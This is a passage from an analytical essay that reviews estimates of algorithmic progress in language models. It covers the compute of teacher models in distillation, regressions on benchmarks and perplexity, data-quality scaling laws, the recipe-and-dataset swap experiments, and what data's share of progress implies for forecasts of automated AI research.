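The uncounted compute of teacher models can affect all of these estimates. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives figures for one example, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developers used its outputs to train smaller models, including a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen 2.5 family. That student scored 92.8% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 97.3% for R1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 49.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1.

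Assume that the student's original training used 18 trillion tokens, the figure Scher gives for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and that the distillation used 4 billion tokens of R1's output, which Epoch AI considers enough. Running a model takes roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and R1 has 37 billion active parameters. The costs are then approximately:

| Cost | Training or running compute (FLOP) |
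|---|---|
| Training the student before distillation | 7.6 × 10²³ |
| Training the student on R1's output | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Running R1 to write that output | 3.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Training R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ |

If we count only the first two rows, the student comes close to R1 on MATH with about a fifth of the compute. Adding the third row, the compute R1 used to generate the synthetic text, changes almost nothing, even if R1 had to write ten answers for each one kept. Adding the fourth row, R1's own training, raises the student's total above R1's, so the apparent saving comes from leaving that training out.

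There is no obviously correct way to divide the compute spent on a teacher model among its students. If a hundred students learn from R1, its compute could be split equally among them or assigned entirely to the first. A company deciding whether to train another student can reasonably ignore that compute because it has already been spent, but a researcher asking how fast the field learned to train models without stronger predecessors can't ignore it.

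Uncounted compute raises the estimated *rate* of progress only if its contribution grows over time. If distillation had reduced every model's training compute fivefold in every year, all models would look more efficient by the same factor and the trend would be unchanged. But if no models used distillation at the start of a two-year period and all did by the end, the same fivefold reduction would multiply the estimated yearly rate by the square root of five, turning 3× into 6.7×.

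The amount of compute that distillation saves depends on the test. Epoch AI found that distilling R1 into Qwen models reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold. Part of the evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens. Its training involved more than distillation, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound. Distilled models may also be more heavily tuned to benchmarks, and OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. An estimate based on mathematics and coding would miss this weakness.

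### Which estimates exclude distilled models?

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from both the perplexity regression and their main capability estimate. Including them in the capability estimate added Qwen 2.5 to the model families used to estimate the slope and lowered the result only from 6× to about 5× a year. Perhaps distillation has little effect on the most capable models, which is plausible if they rarely have a stronger teacher. Or the original exclusion may have missed so many distilled models that dropping it made little difference.

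*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that public information often doesn't reveal whether a model is distilled. Even OpenAI's o3, then one of the most capable models, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Models trained on synthetic data are even harder to exclude, because many recent models probably used some, developers rarely say how much, and there is no natural cut-off for exclusion. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, so a developer's own account of how it trained a model may not be enough to classify it.

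The estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Outcome | Gain per year | Interval | Treatment of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Perplexity on fixed test texts | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | Counts tokens. Quality stays in the residual. Excludes distilled models. |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main | Capability score from 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× across families | Same data within each family for the slope. Changes over time stay in b. Excludes models known to be distilled. |
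| The same, with distilled models | Same | 5× | 2× to 40× across families | As above, but with distillation and more synthetic data included. |
| The same, regression on compute and date | Same | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) | The coefficient on the date absorbs data quality. |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted) | 2× to 200× (80%, around an overall view of 20×) | No control. Deliberately includes distilled models. |
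| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× (95%) | Assumes little change of data within families. Changes over time stay in A. |

The difference between 3× on perplexity and 6× on benchmarks can't simply be attributed to exam-like data, which would then account for 39% of the benchmark gain on a log scale. The perplexity sample ends in 2023 and leaves out post-training, while the benchmark samples include reasoning models from 2024 and 2025. The intervals also overlap almost completely, and the time-horizon estimate is close to the perplexity one even though it includes some post-training.

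Excluding distilled models doesn't lower the estimates to a rate that architecture could easily explain, either. Ho makes this point in his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI and says he is not yet convinced that the numbers add up. If distillation and synthetic data caused most progress, samples that exclude models trained with them should show much slower progress, and so far they don't. One possible reason is that the samples don't exclude all such models.

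### Missing compute figures

Ho's essay collects these estimates but does not add a new regression. Extending the old regressions to current models would be difficult because developers of closed models have largely stopped publishing the necessary data. A table that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 comparison of open and closed models gives capability scores for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4 to 4.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, but no training compute for any of them. The table labels its compute figures for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP) "Speculative".

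Open models have compute estimates more often than closed models do, although GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6 have none in the same table. An updated regression would therefore depend heavily on open models. Many of these come from Chinese developers, including two of the companies that Anthropic accused of distilling from Claude.

In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 142 with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 146 with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times less. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, but even if the models were equal, compute efficiency would have improved by roughly 15× a year. Some of that gain may come from DeepSeek's own improvements in architecture and data. If Anthropic's accusation is right, some may also come from training on Claude's outputs, but the table can't be used to work out how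 much.

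## Has any fitted model separated data from architecture and training choices?

Patel and Han have come closest to separating data from methods, by training new models instead of reanalysing old ones. They combined model recipes from different years with datasets from different years and found that better data had brought the larger gain. Regressions on historical models separate the two much less, and the scaling laws that contain a term for data quality describe their authors' own experiments. Even in Patel and Han's results, data's share of progress could be anything from about half to nine-tenths, depending on whether one counts the gain from data or the gain from methods first.

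### An effect for each developer

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson fit a regression to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their outcome is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their equation is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀(compute) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Here y is the score corrected for lucky guesses, and δ_t is an effect for each of three release periods. The term ν_j is an effect, measured relative to small developers, for each of ten major developers and for groups of medium-sized and large developers. The term ε is whatever these terms don't explain about an individual model.

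Dividing an effect by β_c converts it into factors of ten of compute, so an effect of δ is worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β_c). With β_c at 0.789, the published coefficients give:

| Comparison | Coefficient | Equivalent multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Released July 2024 to March 2025, relative to October 2022 to September 2023 | 0.692 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek, relative to small developers | 0.282 | 2.3 |
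| Meta, relative to small developers | 0.535 | 4.8 |
| Qwen, relative to small developers | 0.667 | 7.0 |
| Microsoft, relative to small developers | 1.407 | about 61 |

The developer effects improve on the assumption that all models from the same year are equally efficient. If one company always has both better text and larger training runs, ν_j absorbs the constant part of its advantage, so that part no longer distorts the estimated benefit of compute. This removes some of the selection bias that worries Whitfill, but not the bias that arises when a company's data improve as its budgets grow.

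But ν_j is itself a residual that combines data and method. It can be written as ν_data + ν_method, but every model from a developer has the same sum, so the regression can't estimate either part. Mertens and colleagues define the effect broadly, including fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and good engineering. Microsoft's large effect may come largely from data. Its small Phi models learned largely from textbook-style text, much of it written by other models, but the regression would give the same estimate if Microsoft had found a better optimiser instead.

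Teacher models are a problem here too. Mertens and colleagues track the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro. Training compute fell fiftyfold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The researchers attribute the saving about equally to shared progress and to developers' own techniques. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as the teacher. By the 6ND rule, that retraining alone takes about 10^21.4 FLOP, so the fiftyfold saving appears to leave out the training of the larger model.

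The time effect mixes data and methods in the same way, because "shared" progress includes filtered datasets that anyone can download. All the measured progress came between the first period and the second, so it doesn't look like a steady trend. The coefficient is 0.702 for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, and 0.692 for the last. When the regression covers only the 122 models from major developers, the 7.5× estimate falls to about 2.2×, and the underlying coefficient (0.307, with a standard error of 0.230) is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

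Adding an effect for each base model (the pretrained network from which developers make fine-tuned versions) would not separate pretraining data from architecture, because all versions of a base model share both. The sample would allow such effects, since 770 of the leaderboard entries derive from only 211 base models.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave all the models the same extra training before testing them. This let them remove one kind of data progress without knowing what any model had been trained on.

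By "training on the test task" they mean using knowledge of a test when choosing what a model learns from, as when a developer adds multiple-choice questions to the pretraining text. They don't mean leaking the test questions themselves, and they consider the practice legitimate. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θ × New

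In this equation, r is the score from guessing, C is the pretraining compute, and c_e is the point on the log scale at which scores begin to rise above guessing. "New" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. The coefficient θ is therefore the average advantage of newer models at equal compute, a simple version of the residual.

They then fine-tuned every model for three epochs and fitted the equation again. For knowledge tests they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, some 30 million tokens in all, and for mathematics about 600,000 worked examples with 200 million tokens. This is tiny compared with pretraining. The advantage of newer models, in percentage points of accuracy, changed as follows:

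| Test | Gap before fine-tuning | Size of the gap after fine-tuning | Significant after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | no |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 19.1 | 0.5 | no |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | no |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 | no |
| BBH (a mixture of hard reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 | no |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | yes |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 1.6 | 1.3 | yes |

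On MMLU and GSM8K, the newer-model term nearly disappears after fine-tuning. The older models gained far more from it, often rising from chance accuracy to well above it, presumably because the newer ones had already seen plenty of similar material. Compute still predicted the scores closely after fine-tuning, with an R² of 0.99 on MMLU, so fine-tuning didn't erase all differences between models.

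Two further experiments support this explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models, which then beat their own untouched versions by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the gaps between newer and older models. They also changed the format of ARC and HellaSwag. When a model had only to assign the highest probability to the right answer, newer models had no significant advantage. When the same questions appeared with options labelled A to D, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Removing the lettered options from MMLU eliminated the newer models' lead there. Much of the apparent progress on MMLU was therefore an improved ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

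The adjustment removes one kind of data progress, the growing resemblance between training text and the test. It doesn't equalise how many tokens a model saw, how well its developers filtered them, or whether a stronger model wrote them, except where those choices made the text more like the test. In practice, the overlap between better text and more test-like text may be large. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 as the cutoff because developers' reports from about then began to describe choices that could improve both. Some developers put instruction data into pretraining, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 selected their text mixtures by checking how small trial models did on benchmarks. Selecting text this way improves general quality and test resemblance together, and later fine-tuning will compensate for only some of that.

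The result also assumes that the extra training reaches saturation, so that a model that has already practised gains nothing more from further practice. The evidence for this is good on MMLU and weaker on the newer tests. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant, which suggests that the fine-tuning data had been a poor match for the ten-option format. The estimates are also imprecise. On GSM8K, newer models' estimated advantage from anything other than test preparation is zero, but the standard error of 3.2 points allows an advantage of up to about 6 points, a third of the original gap.

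Better architectures and better general text can have improved models at equal compute even if θ is zero, because newer models were also trained on many more tokens for their size, which saves money when people use them but wastes training compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, for which Meta used similar training compute. Yet the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted predicts that a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens should do only as well as a model that balances parameters and tokens and uses about a sixth of Llama 2 70B's compute. The match therefore implies a roughly sixfold gain from better text, better methods or both. This is a rough calculation with a law fitted to other text, but it shows how a regression on compute alone can miss progress when the balance between parameters and tokens changes.

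The adjustment also casts some doubt on the 7.5× of shared progress that Mertens and colleagues report. All of that progress came between their first and second periods, and the second begins in October 2023, almost exactly when test preparation seems to have spread. They used MMLU-Pro, where fine-tuning all models the same way removes at least a third of the newer models' lead. Nobody has refitted their regression after giving all 809 models the same preparation.

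### Scaling laws with a term for data quality

A more direct approach is to put data quality into the equation. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, propose

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

where Q runs from just above 0 for useless text to 1 for perfectly clean text. This adds exactly the term that Ho and colleagues' regression lacks, so it is worth seeing how the researchers measured Q. They created the differences in quality themselves. They took clean samples of C4 with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, and in a chosen fraction of the documents replaced half the tokens with random ones. If they spoiled 25% of the documents, Q was 0.75. Seven levels of noise, three dataset sizes and three repetitions made 63 training runs, all with one small model, and another 63 runs covered English-to-German translation.

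For language modelling they estimated β at 0.396 and γ at 0.401, and they interpreted a γ below one as a sign that models are robust to bad text. But γ describes the effect of quality on the whole data term, D^β × Q^γ, rather than on the number of tokens. That term equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, so the effective number of tokens is D × Q^(γ/β). For language modelling γ/β is 1.01, so a corpus with half its documents spoiled is equivalent to almost exactly half as many clean tokens, as if the spoiled documents contributed nothing. Their conclusion holds better for translation, where γ/β is 0.69 and the same damage leaves 62% of the effective data.

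In the earlier notation, Q^(γ/β) is q_data. If somebody could assign a Q to the text behind every historical model, a regression could estimate q_data and leave q_alg for the date coefficient, provided the two hadn't moved too closely together. But Q is hard to measure for real text. Random tokens are easy to count, whereas a collection of pages that Reddit users liked doesn't differ from a modern filtered crawl by a known fraction of noise. Subramanyam and colleagues also define their cleaned sample of C4 as having a Q of 1, the maximum, so the scale has no room for newer collections that train better models than C4 does.

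Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, work with differences in quality that occur naturally. They began with 3.7 trillion tokens of deduplicated web text, scored each document with two automatic quality classifiers, and sorted the documents into six bands. They then trained nine models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on three different mixtures of these bands, 27 runs in all. Their law adds up the "information" a model gains from each band d:

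information from band d = f_d × M_d × log K × (1 − e^(−λR_d / log K))

Here f_d is the value of a token in that band, M_d is the number of distinct tokens drawn from it, R_d is how often the average token repeats, and K is the total number of training tokens. The rate λ depends on the size of the model. The expression in brackets grows more slowly with each repetition, so the tenth reading of a page adds less than the first. Loss falls as total information rises, with an exponent of 0.044, so doubling the information lowers the loss by about 3%.

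The law predicted the results of runs with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens with an average error of 0.15%. It also explains why a larger share of excellent text can produce a worse model. The richest mixture took 80% of its tokens from the top 5% of documents, which meant repeating that text about 16 times. An 850-million-parameter model trained on it finished with a higher loss than one trained on a more varied mixture that repeated the best documents about ten times. The same filtered dataset can therefore be worth many extra tokens in a short run and few in a long one, so a historical regression would need to account for how much good text each developer had as well as how good it was.

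All 27 runs used the same transformer design, so the law doesn't measure progress in methods. The same is true of Subramanyam and colleagues' experiments. No published fit seems to have applied a data-quality term like theirs or Liu and colleagues' to models from different years and developers. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which may come closest, predicts benchmark scores for 92 open models from their size, token count, and features of their architecture and training text, such as the proportion of computer code. But a dataset's make-up differs from its quality, and correlations among finished models don't establish which design choice caused a better score.

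### Swapping recipes and datasets

If old recipes and datasets survive, researchers can produce the missing combinations themselves. DataComp-LM, a public benchmark for dataset design, fixes the training recipe and lets entrants vary the corpus, which fills in one row of the simplified grid used earlier to illustrate collinearity. This isolates the benefit of a better dataset for that recipe, but it can't show how much recipes have improved or whether an older one would have benefited equally. Gundlach and colleagues' C4 experiments fill in a column by fixing the dataset and varying the design.

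For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published model recipe and a public dataset to represent what was openly known, then trained a model on every combination of recipe and dataset. The recipes, which cover the architecture, optimiser, initial values and learning-rate schedule, range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens, so the results exclude improvements in either.

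They trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and picked the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same dataset. They then compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

To convert scores into compute, they took the score that the older recipe or dataset reached at 10¹⁹ FLOP and found the smallest budget at which the newer one reached it. Six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold (1.51× a year), and six years of better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold (1.24× a year). Patel and Han describe the data gain as 3.24 times the recipe gain, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On a log scale, where gains add up, the ratio is 1.9.

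Dataset size can't explain much of the 12.0×. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion. A model trained at that ratio didn't need to repeat the old dataset, so the dataset's disadvantage came from the content of its text.

Patel and Han also checked whether the gains depend on each other. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP they trained all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven datasets, then fitted

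OLMES score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

This explained 88% of the variance in the scores. They conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, so a new recipe doesn't need new data to be useful. If so, the credit data gets would depend little on whether one changes the data first or last, which was the problem described earlier.

### Fifteenfold or forty-fourfold?

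Their own figures for compute suggest that the problem does arise. If the gains were independent, changing the recipe and the dataset together would multiply them, for a total of about 44× (12.0 × 3.7). But when Patel and Han measured the joint change directly, from the 2019 recipe on the 2019 dataset to the 2025 recipe on the 2025 dataset, they found a gain of 1.57× a year. That compounds to about 15× over six years, roughly a third of the expected 44×.

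Data's share of progress then depends on the order of counting. Suppose one changes the dataset first. Data get credit for the full 12.0×, and the recipe for only the remaining 15/12.0, or 1.25×. If one changes the recipe first, it gets the full 3.7× and leaves 15/3.7, or about 4.0×, for data. Patel and Han don't publish this calculation, which follows from their factors:

| Order | Gain credited to data | Gain credited to recipes | Data's share of the log gain |
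|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset first | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.0× | 3.7× | 52% |
| Average of the two orders | 7.0× | 2.1× | 72% |
| Gains simply multiplied to 44× | 12.0× | 3.7× | 66% |

Data have the larger share in every row, though only barely in the second. The range is also calculated as if the measured factors were exact. Patel and Han's one-standard-deviation interval for the joint gain is 1.49× to 1.65× a year, or 11× to 20× over six years. At 11×, data's shares are 45% and 104%. The 104% would mean that newer recipes slightly reduced efficiency once the data had improved. At 20×, the shares are 56% and 83%.

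The calculation assumes that each single gain was measured with the other ingredient at its 2019 version. If the other ingredient were at its 2025 version instead, the two shares would be the same, but each would belong to the opposite order. If it came from a year in between, the single gains would not bound the shares as neatly.

Chance could explain the missing part, but this is unlikely. Separate gains of 1.51× and 1.24× should combine to 1.87× a year, and 1.57× is about 2.3 standard deviations below that if the errors in the three rates are independent. The true errors are probably larger, since Patel and Han warn that limited tuning makes their model estimates less certain than the error bars indicate.

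The two kinds of improvement may partly substitute for each other. For example, a better optimiser may help most when the text is messy, so cleaning the text would remove some of its advantage. Run size is another possible explanation. The 2025 recipe and dataset together match the baseline with only about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a fifteenth of the baseline's budget, so the joint comparison tests the new recipe in a much smaller run than the recipe-only comparison does. If newer recipes help less in small runs, the joint gain will fall short of 44× even if recipe and dataset don't affect each other at any given size.

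The 88% doesn't rule out either explanation. It describes scores at a single budget, while the multipliers come from whole curves and from a comparison across budgets. Each of the 49 cells also had only one training run, so the unexplained 12% could be interaction or noise. And an additive fit can do well over the whole grid but be far off in one cell, such as the one with the newest recipe and the newest dataset, which matters most for the joint gain.

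### Scale, test and choice of datasets

GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in this experiment. Patel and Han think better data might matter less for large models. A large network has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text, while a small one has to use its limited capacity selectively. Aggressive filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times, and Liu and colleagues' richest mixture did worse under such repetition. Developers often train models on far more tokens than the compute-optimal number, which makes the shortage worse.

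The experiment may also undervalue recipes because many changes to architecture and training are meant to keep very large runs stable or fit them into memory. These changes let developers use more compute, but they don't help small runs that would have succeeded anyway. Patel and Han therefore caution against treating their result as proof that work on models mattered little.

The choice of test probably increases the measured contribution of data, because UltraFineWeb's filter may have selected text that especially suits tests such as OLMES. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material transfers poorly to general multiple-choice questions, and they expect that a coding test would reward different datasets. Repeating the experiment with Dominguez-Olmedo and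 colleagues' adjustment, which would mean fine-tuning every model in the grid on the same questions before scoring it, would help. If the 12.0× fell sharply, much of it would have come from text that resembled the test, whereas little change would suggest that filtering had improved the text more generally.

The result also depends on which recipe and dataset represent each year. The 12.0× figure compares only the first dataset with the last, so a different choice for 2019 or 2025 would change it. Nearly all the datasets are selections from the same public web crawl. The comparison leaves out synthetic text, writing commissioned from experts, newly acquired sources and everything developers do after pretraining.

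Finally, the experiment splits a smaller gain than the regressions measure. Ho's 3× a year would compound to about 730× over six years, while Patel and Han found 15×, or about 41% of that on a log scale. They attribute the gap partly to innovations that help only in larger runs or with longer contexts, and also to better tokenizers and their use of a different kind of test. Applying a 72% share to the whole regression residual assumes that data and methods split the other 59% in the same proportion, but the reasons Patel and Han give for the gap point mostly to methods.

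## How large a share do researchers give to data, and what does it change in forecasts?

In Patel and Han's experiment, data accounted for between about half and nine-tenths of the gain in small models, but nobody has published a similar experiment at the scale of a commercial model. Views about larger models rest mostly on judgement, and few include a percentage. The share matters most in forecasts of what will happen when AI systems take over AI research, because the supply of data that developers buy from people may not speed up along with the research.

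### The case for data

Millidge thinks that better data account for a large part, though not all, of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His claim, from August 2025, mainly concerns the preceding three years. He wants forecasters to model compute, algorithms and data separately.

His main argument is that model designs have changed too little to explain the results. He says Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, with practically the same architecture and training setup. He counts reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers as a major advance in method, but adds that it depends heavily on the data. He also points to Microsoft's Phi models, which improved a lot at a fixed size and compute budget. Finally, he cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples and each took in around $1 billion a year.

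Millidge acknowledges that he presents no detailed evidence, and his examples do not isolate the effect of better data. He notes that Qwen3's datasets were bigger as well as better, and regressions already count extra tokens as scaling. Part of the Phi models' efficiency comes from the uncounted compute of the models that generated much of their training text.

A commenter on Millidge's essay raised the more basic objection that the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues calculated comes from loss on old test texts, whereas Millidge is talking about the tasks people want models to do. Steven Byrnes similarly argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better training data help only slightly with perplexity on a fixed text. That seems too strong, since Wikipedia and other high-quality text reduced the rebuilt GPT-3's perplexity on WikiText by about a third. But the objection shows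 that Millidge could be right about benchmarks and still be wrong about the eight-month figure.

### Do the numbers add up?

Ho reaches a similar view by asking what else could explain such fast progress. His 2026 essay for Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At his best guess of 10× a year, compute efficiency would have improved about a millionfold over that period. DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture-of-experts design and newer forms of attention, but Ho doesn't see how such changes could account for a millionfold gain. He writes that "the bulk of this comes from better data" and gives scale-dependent gains an important role too, but he isn't sure the numbers add up with either explanation.

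Ho cites a rate of 2.23× a year for progress in methods at 10²³ FLOP, taken from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. As a rough estimate, dividing a total of 10× a year by 2.23 leaves 4.5× a year for data, post-training and everything else, which compounds to about 8,000× over six years. Patel and Han measured a 12× gain from six years of better datasets. Synthetic text, expert-written examples, distillation and new post-training methods would have to supply most of the remaining factor of nearly 700.

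If total progress was 3× a year, the same subtraction leaves only about 6× over six years, which better filtering alone could explain. The mismatch may therefore come more from the guess of 10× than from data. Ho warns that there is no clean way to compare his rate with Gundlach and colleagues', so these figures are only rough estimates.

Ho's one observation that favours data over scale is that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, even though scale-dependent gains need that growth. But new post-training methods could also explain the improvement, so the observation doesn't establish how much data contributed.

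### An itemised account

Byrnes tries to list the improvements one kind at a time. He says he has no experience of training language models and wrote the account quickly, then revised it heavily in February 2026 after criticism. It has five categories:

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimiser, tokenizer | A large gain from well-tuned transformers, then probably less than 10× from 2018 to 2026, or about 30% a year |
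| Longer context | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, but no figure |
| Optimisation for particular hardware and setups | Faster attention code, less precise number formats | Perhaps 20× over a crude early version, or 3× over one some months older, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert examples, synthetic text, distillation, filtering | Important for benchmarks, but no general figure |
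| Changes that don't translate well into efficiency | Training on human feedback, long reasoning, images, tools | No figure |

Byrnes tests the account on nanochat, Karpathy's inexpensive language model. Training nanochat to match GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, takes about $73 of computing time. Training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisation and 8× from better data. The 8× reflects nanochat's use of FineWeb-Edu instead of the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2.

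On a log scale, data's 8× accounts for 33% of that 600× saving, 45% if one excludes cheaper hardware, and 56% if one also excludes optimisation. The last figure is the closest to data's share in a regression on training compute, because FLOP counts ignore both the price of chips and how efficiently they run.

Byrnes's 5× factor for learning algorithms works out to 1.26× a year, very close to the 1.24× that Patel and Han measured for model recipes. The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because Byrnes offered one plausible set of factors that multiply to 600 and didn't check them in detail.

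One critic thought Byrnes had underestimated methods and listed techniques in recent models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. The critic also noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same HellaSwag scores as two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Since none of the three used distillation or text aimed at benchmarks, the critic took this as evidence of better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either could be right, because the models differed in both text and method.

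Another commenter objected to separating data from algorithms. Practice problems for reinforcement learning were of little use until researchers had a training method that could exploit them, so the gain came from both. When a model generates its own training examples by playing against itself, the data are the output of an algorithm. This is a good objection to any single estimate of data's share, including Millidge's "large fraction". For a forecast, it's more useful to ask what developers needed to make the improvement and whether they could get more of it.

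### How the rate enters forecasts of automated research

Some forecasters ask whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating their own progress without more computing hardware. They call this a software intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a simple model with software quality A and effective research labour E. A standard equation for such a model is

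(1/A) × dA/dt = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of software quality. The exponent λ describes how much extra research labour helps, β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and k sets the overall pace. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each improvement lets the same hardware run proportionally more of them. E then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. This version leaves out shortages of compute and data.

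Forecasters often combine the exponents into r = λ/β, the returns to software research. If r is 1, doubling all the research effort to date doubles efficiency, and a value above 1 means progress accelerates. When efficiency (A) and research effort (E) have both grown steadily, r equals the yearly growth of ln A divided by that of ln E. An estimate of r is therefore proportional to the log of the yearly rate of software progress, for which forecasters often use the 3× that Ho and colleagues estimated.

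Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that the feedback from automating AI R&D could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill find in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and they have little confidence in the measures of research inputs and outputs behind those estimates.

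This calculation attributes the whole 3× a year to research effort. If developers also bought more expert examples, or trained on the outputs of stronger models, some of the progress came from data that E leaves out, and the estimate of r is too high.

If half the log gain came from such outside data, the remaining gain would be the square root of 3, or about 1.7× a year. One estimate of r for language models, which Tadepalli takes from Ho and Whitfill, is 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Halving the estimate gives 0.95, just below the level at which progress accelerates, but the halved range of about 0.5 to 1.6 still includes values on both sides of that level.

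*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a point at which progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth takes about five weeks. The last column below shows how long a year's worth would take if outside data kept contributing at today's pace while everything else sped up tenfold.

| Share of the log gain from outside data | Rest of the yearly gain | r, if originally 1.89 | Time for a year's worth of progress |
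|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0× | 1.89 | 5 weeks |
| 0.25 | 2.3× | 1.42 | 7 weeks |
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 0.95 | 9 weeks |
| 0.75 | 1.3× | 0.47 | 16 weeks |

These figures assume that the gains add up on a log scale, so slow data collection delays progress but can't stop it. Progress would be slower still if new methods were useless without new data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by making data a separate input to AI capabilities, alongside algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster who uses such a model first has to take data's contribution out of the efficiency rate of 3× a year, or better data will be counted twice.

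Cunningham and colleagues also mention that data might not become a bottleneck, because Ho and colleagues found that most progress in language models was "data-augmenting". This reasoning holds only if models learned to get more from the same text. If the text itself improved, the finding would mean that progress had depended on a supply of better text. The regression can't distinguish these two cases.

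In their rough calibration, progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the current effect at about 9% and rising. They ask AI companies to publish the split of their research spending between people, data and different uses of compute, which would at least show how much developers spend on data.

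Forecasts need to treat teacher models separately because the leading company has no stronger model to learn from. It can let its best model think for longer and then train on the results, as Forethought suggests in its September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks. But that uses compute, which these forecasts hold fixed. A rate of progress estimated from models that learned from stronger ones will therefore be too high for the leading company.

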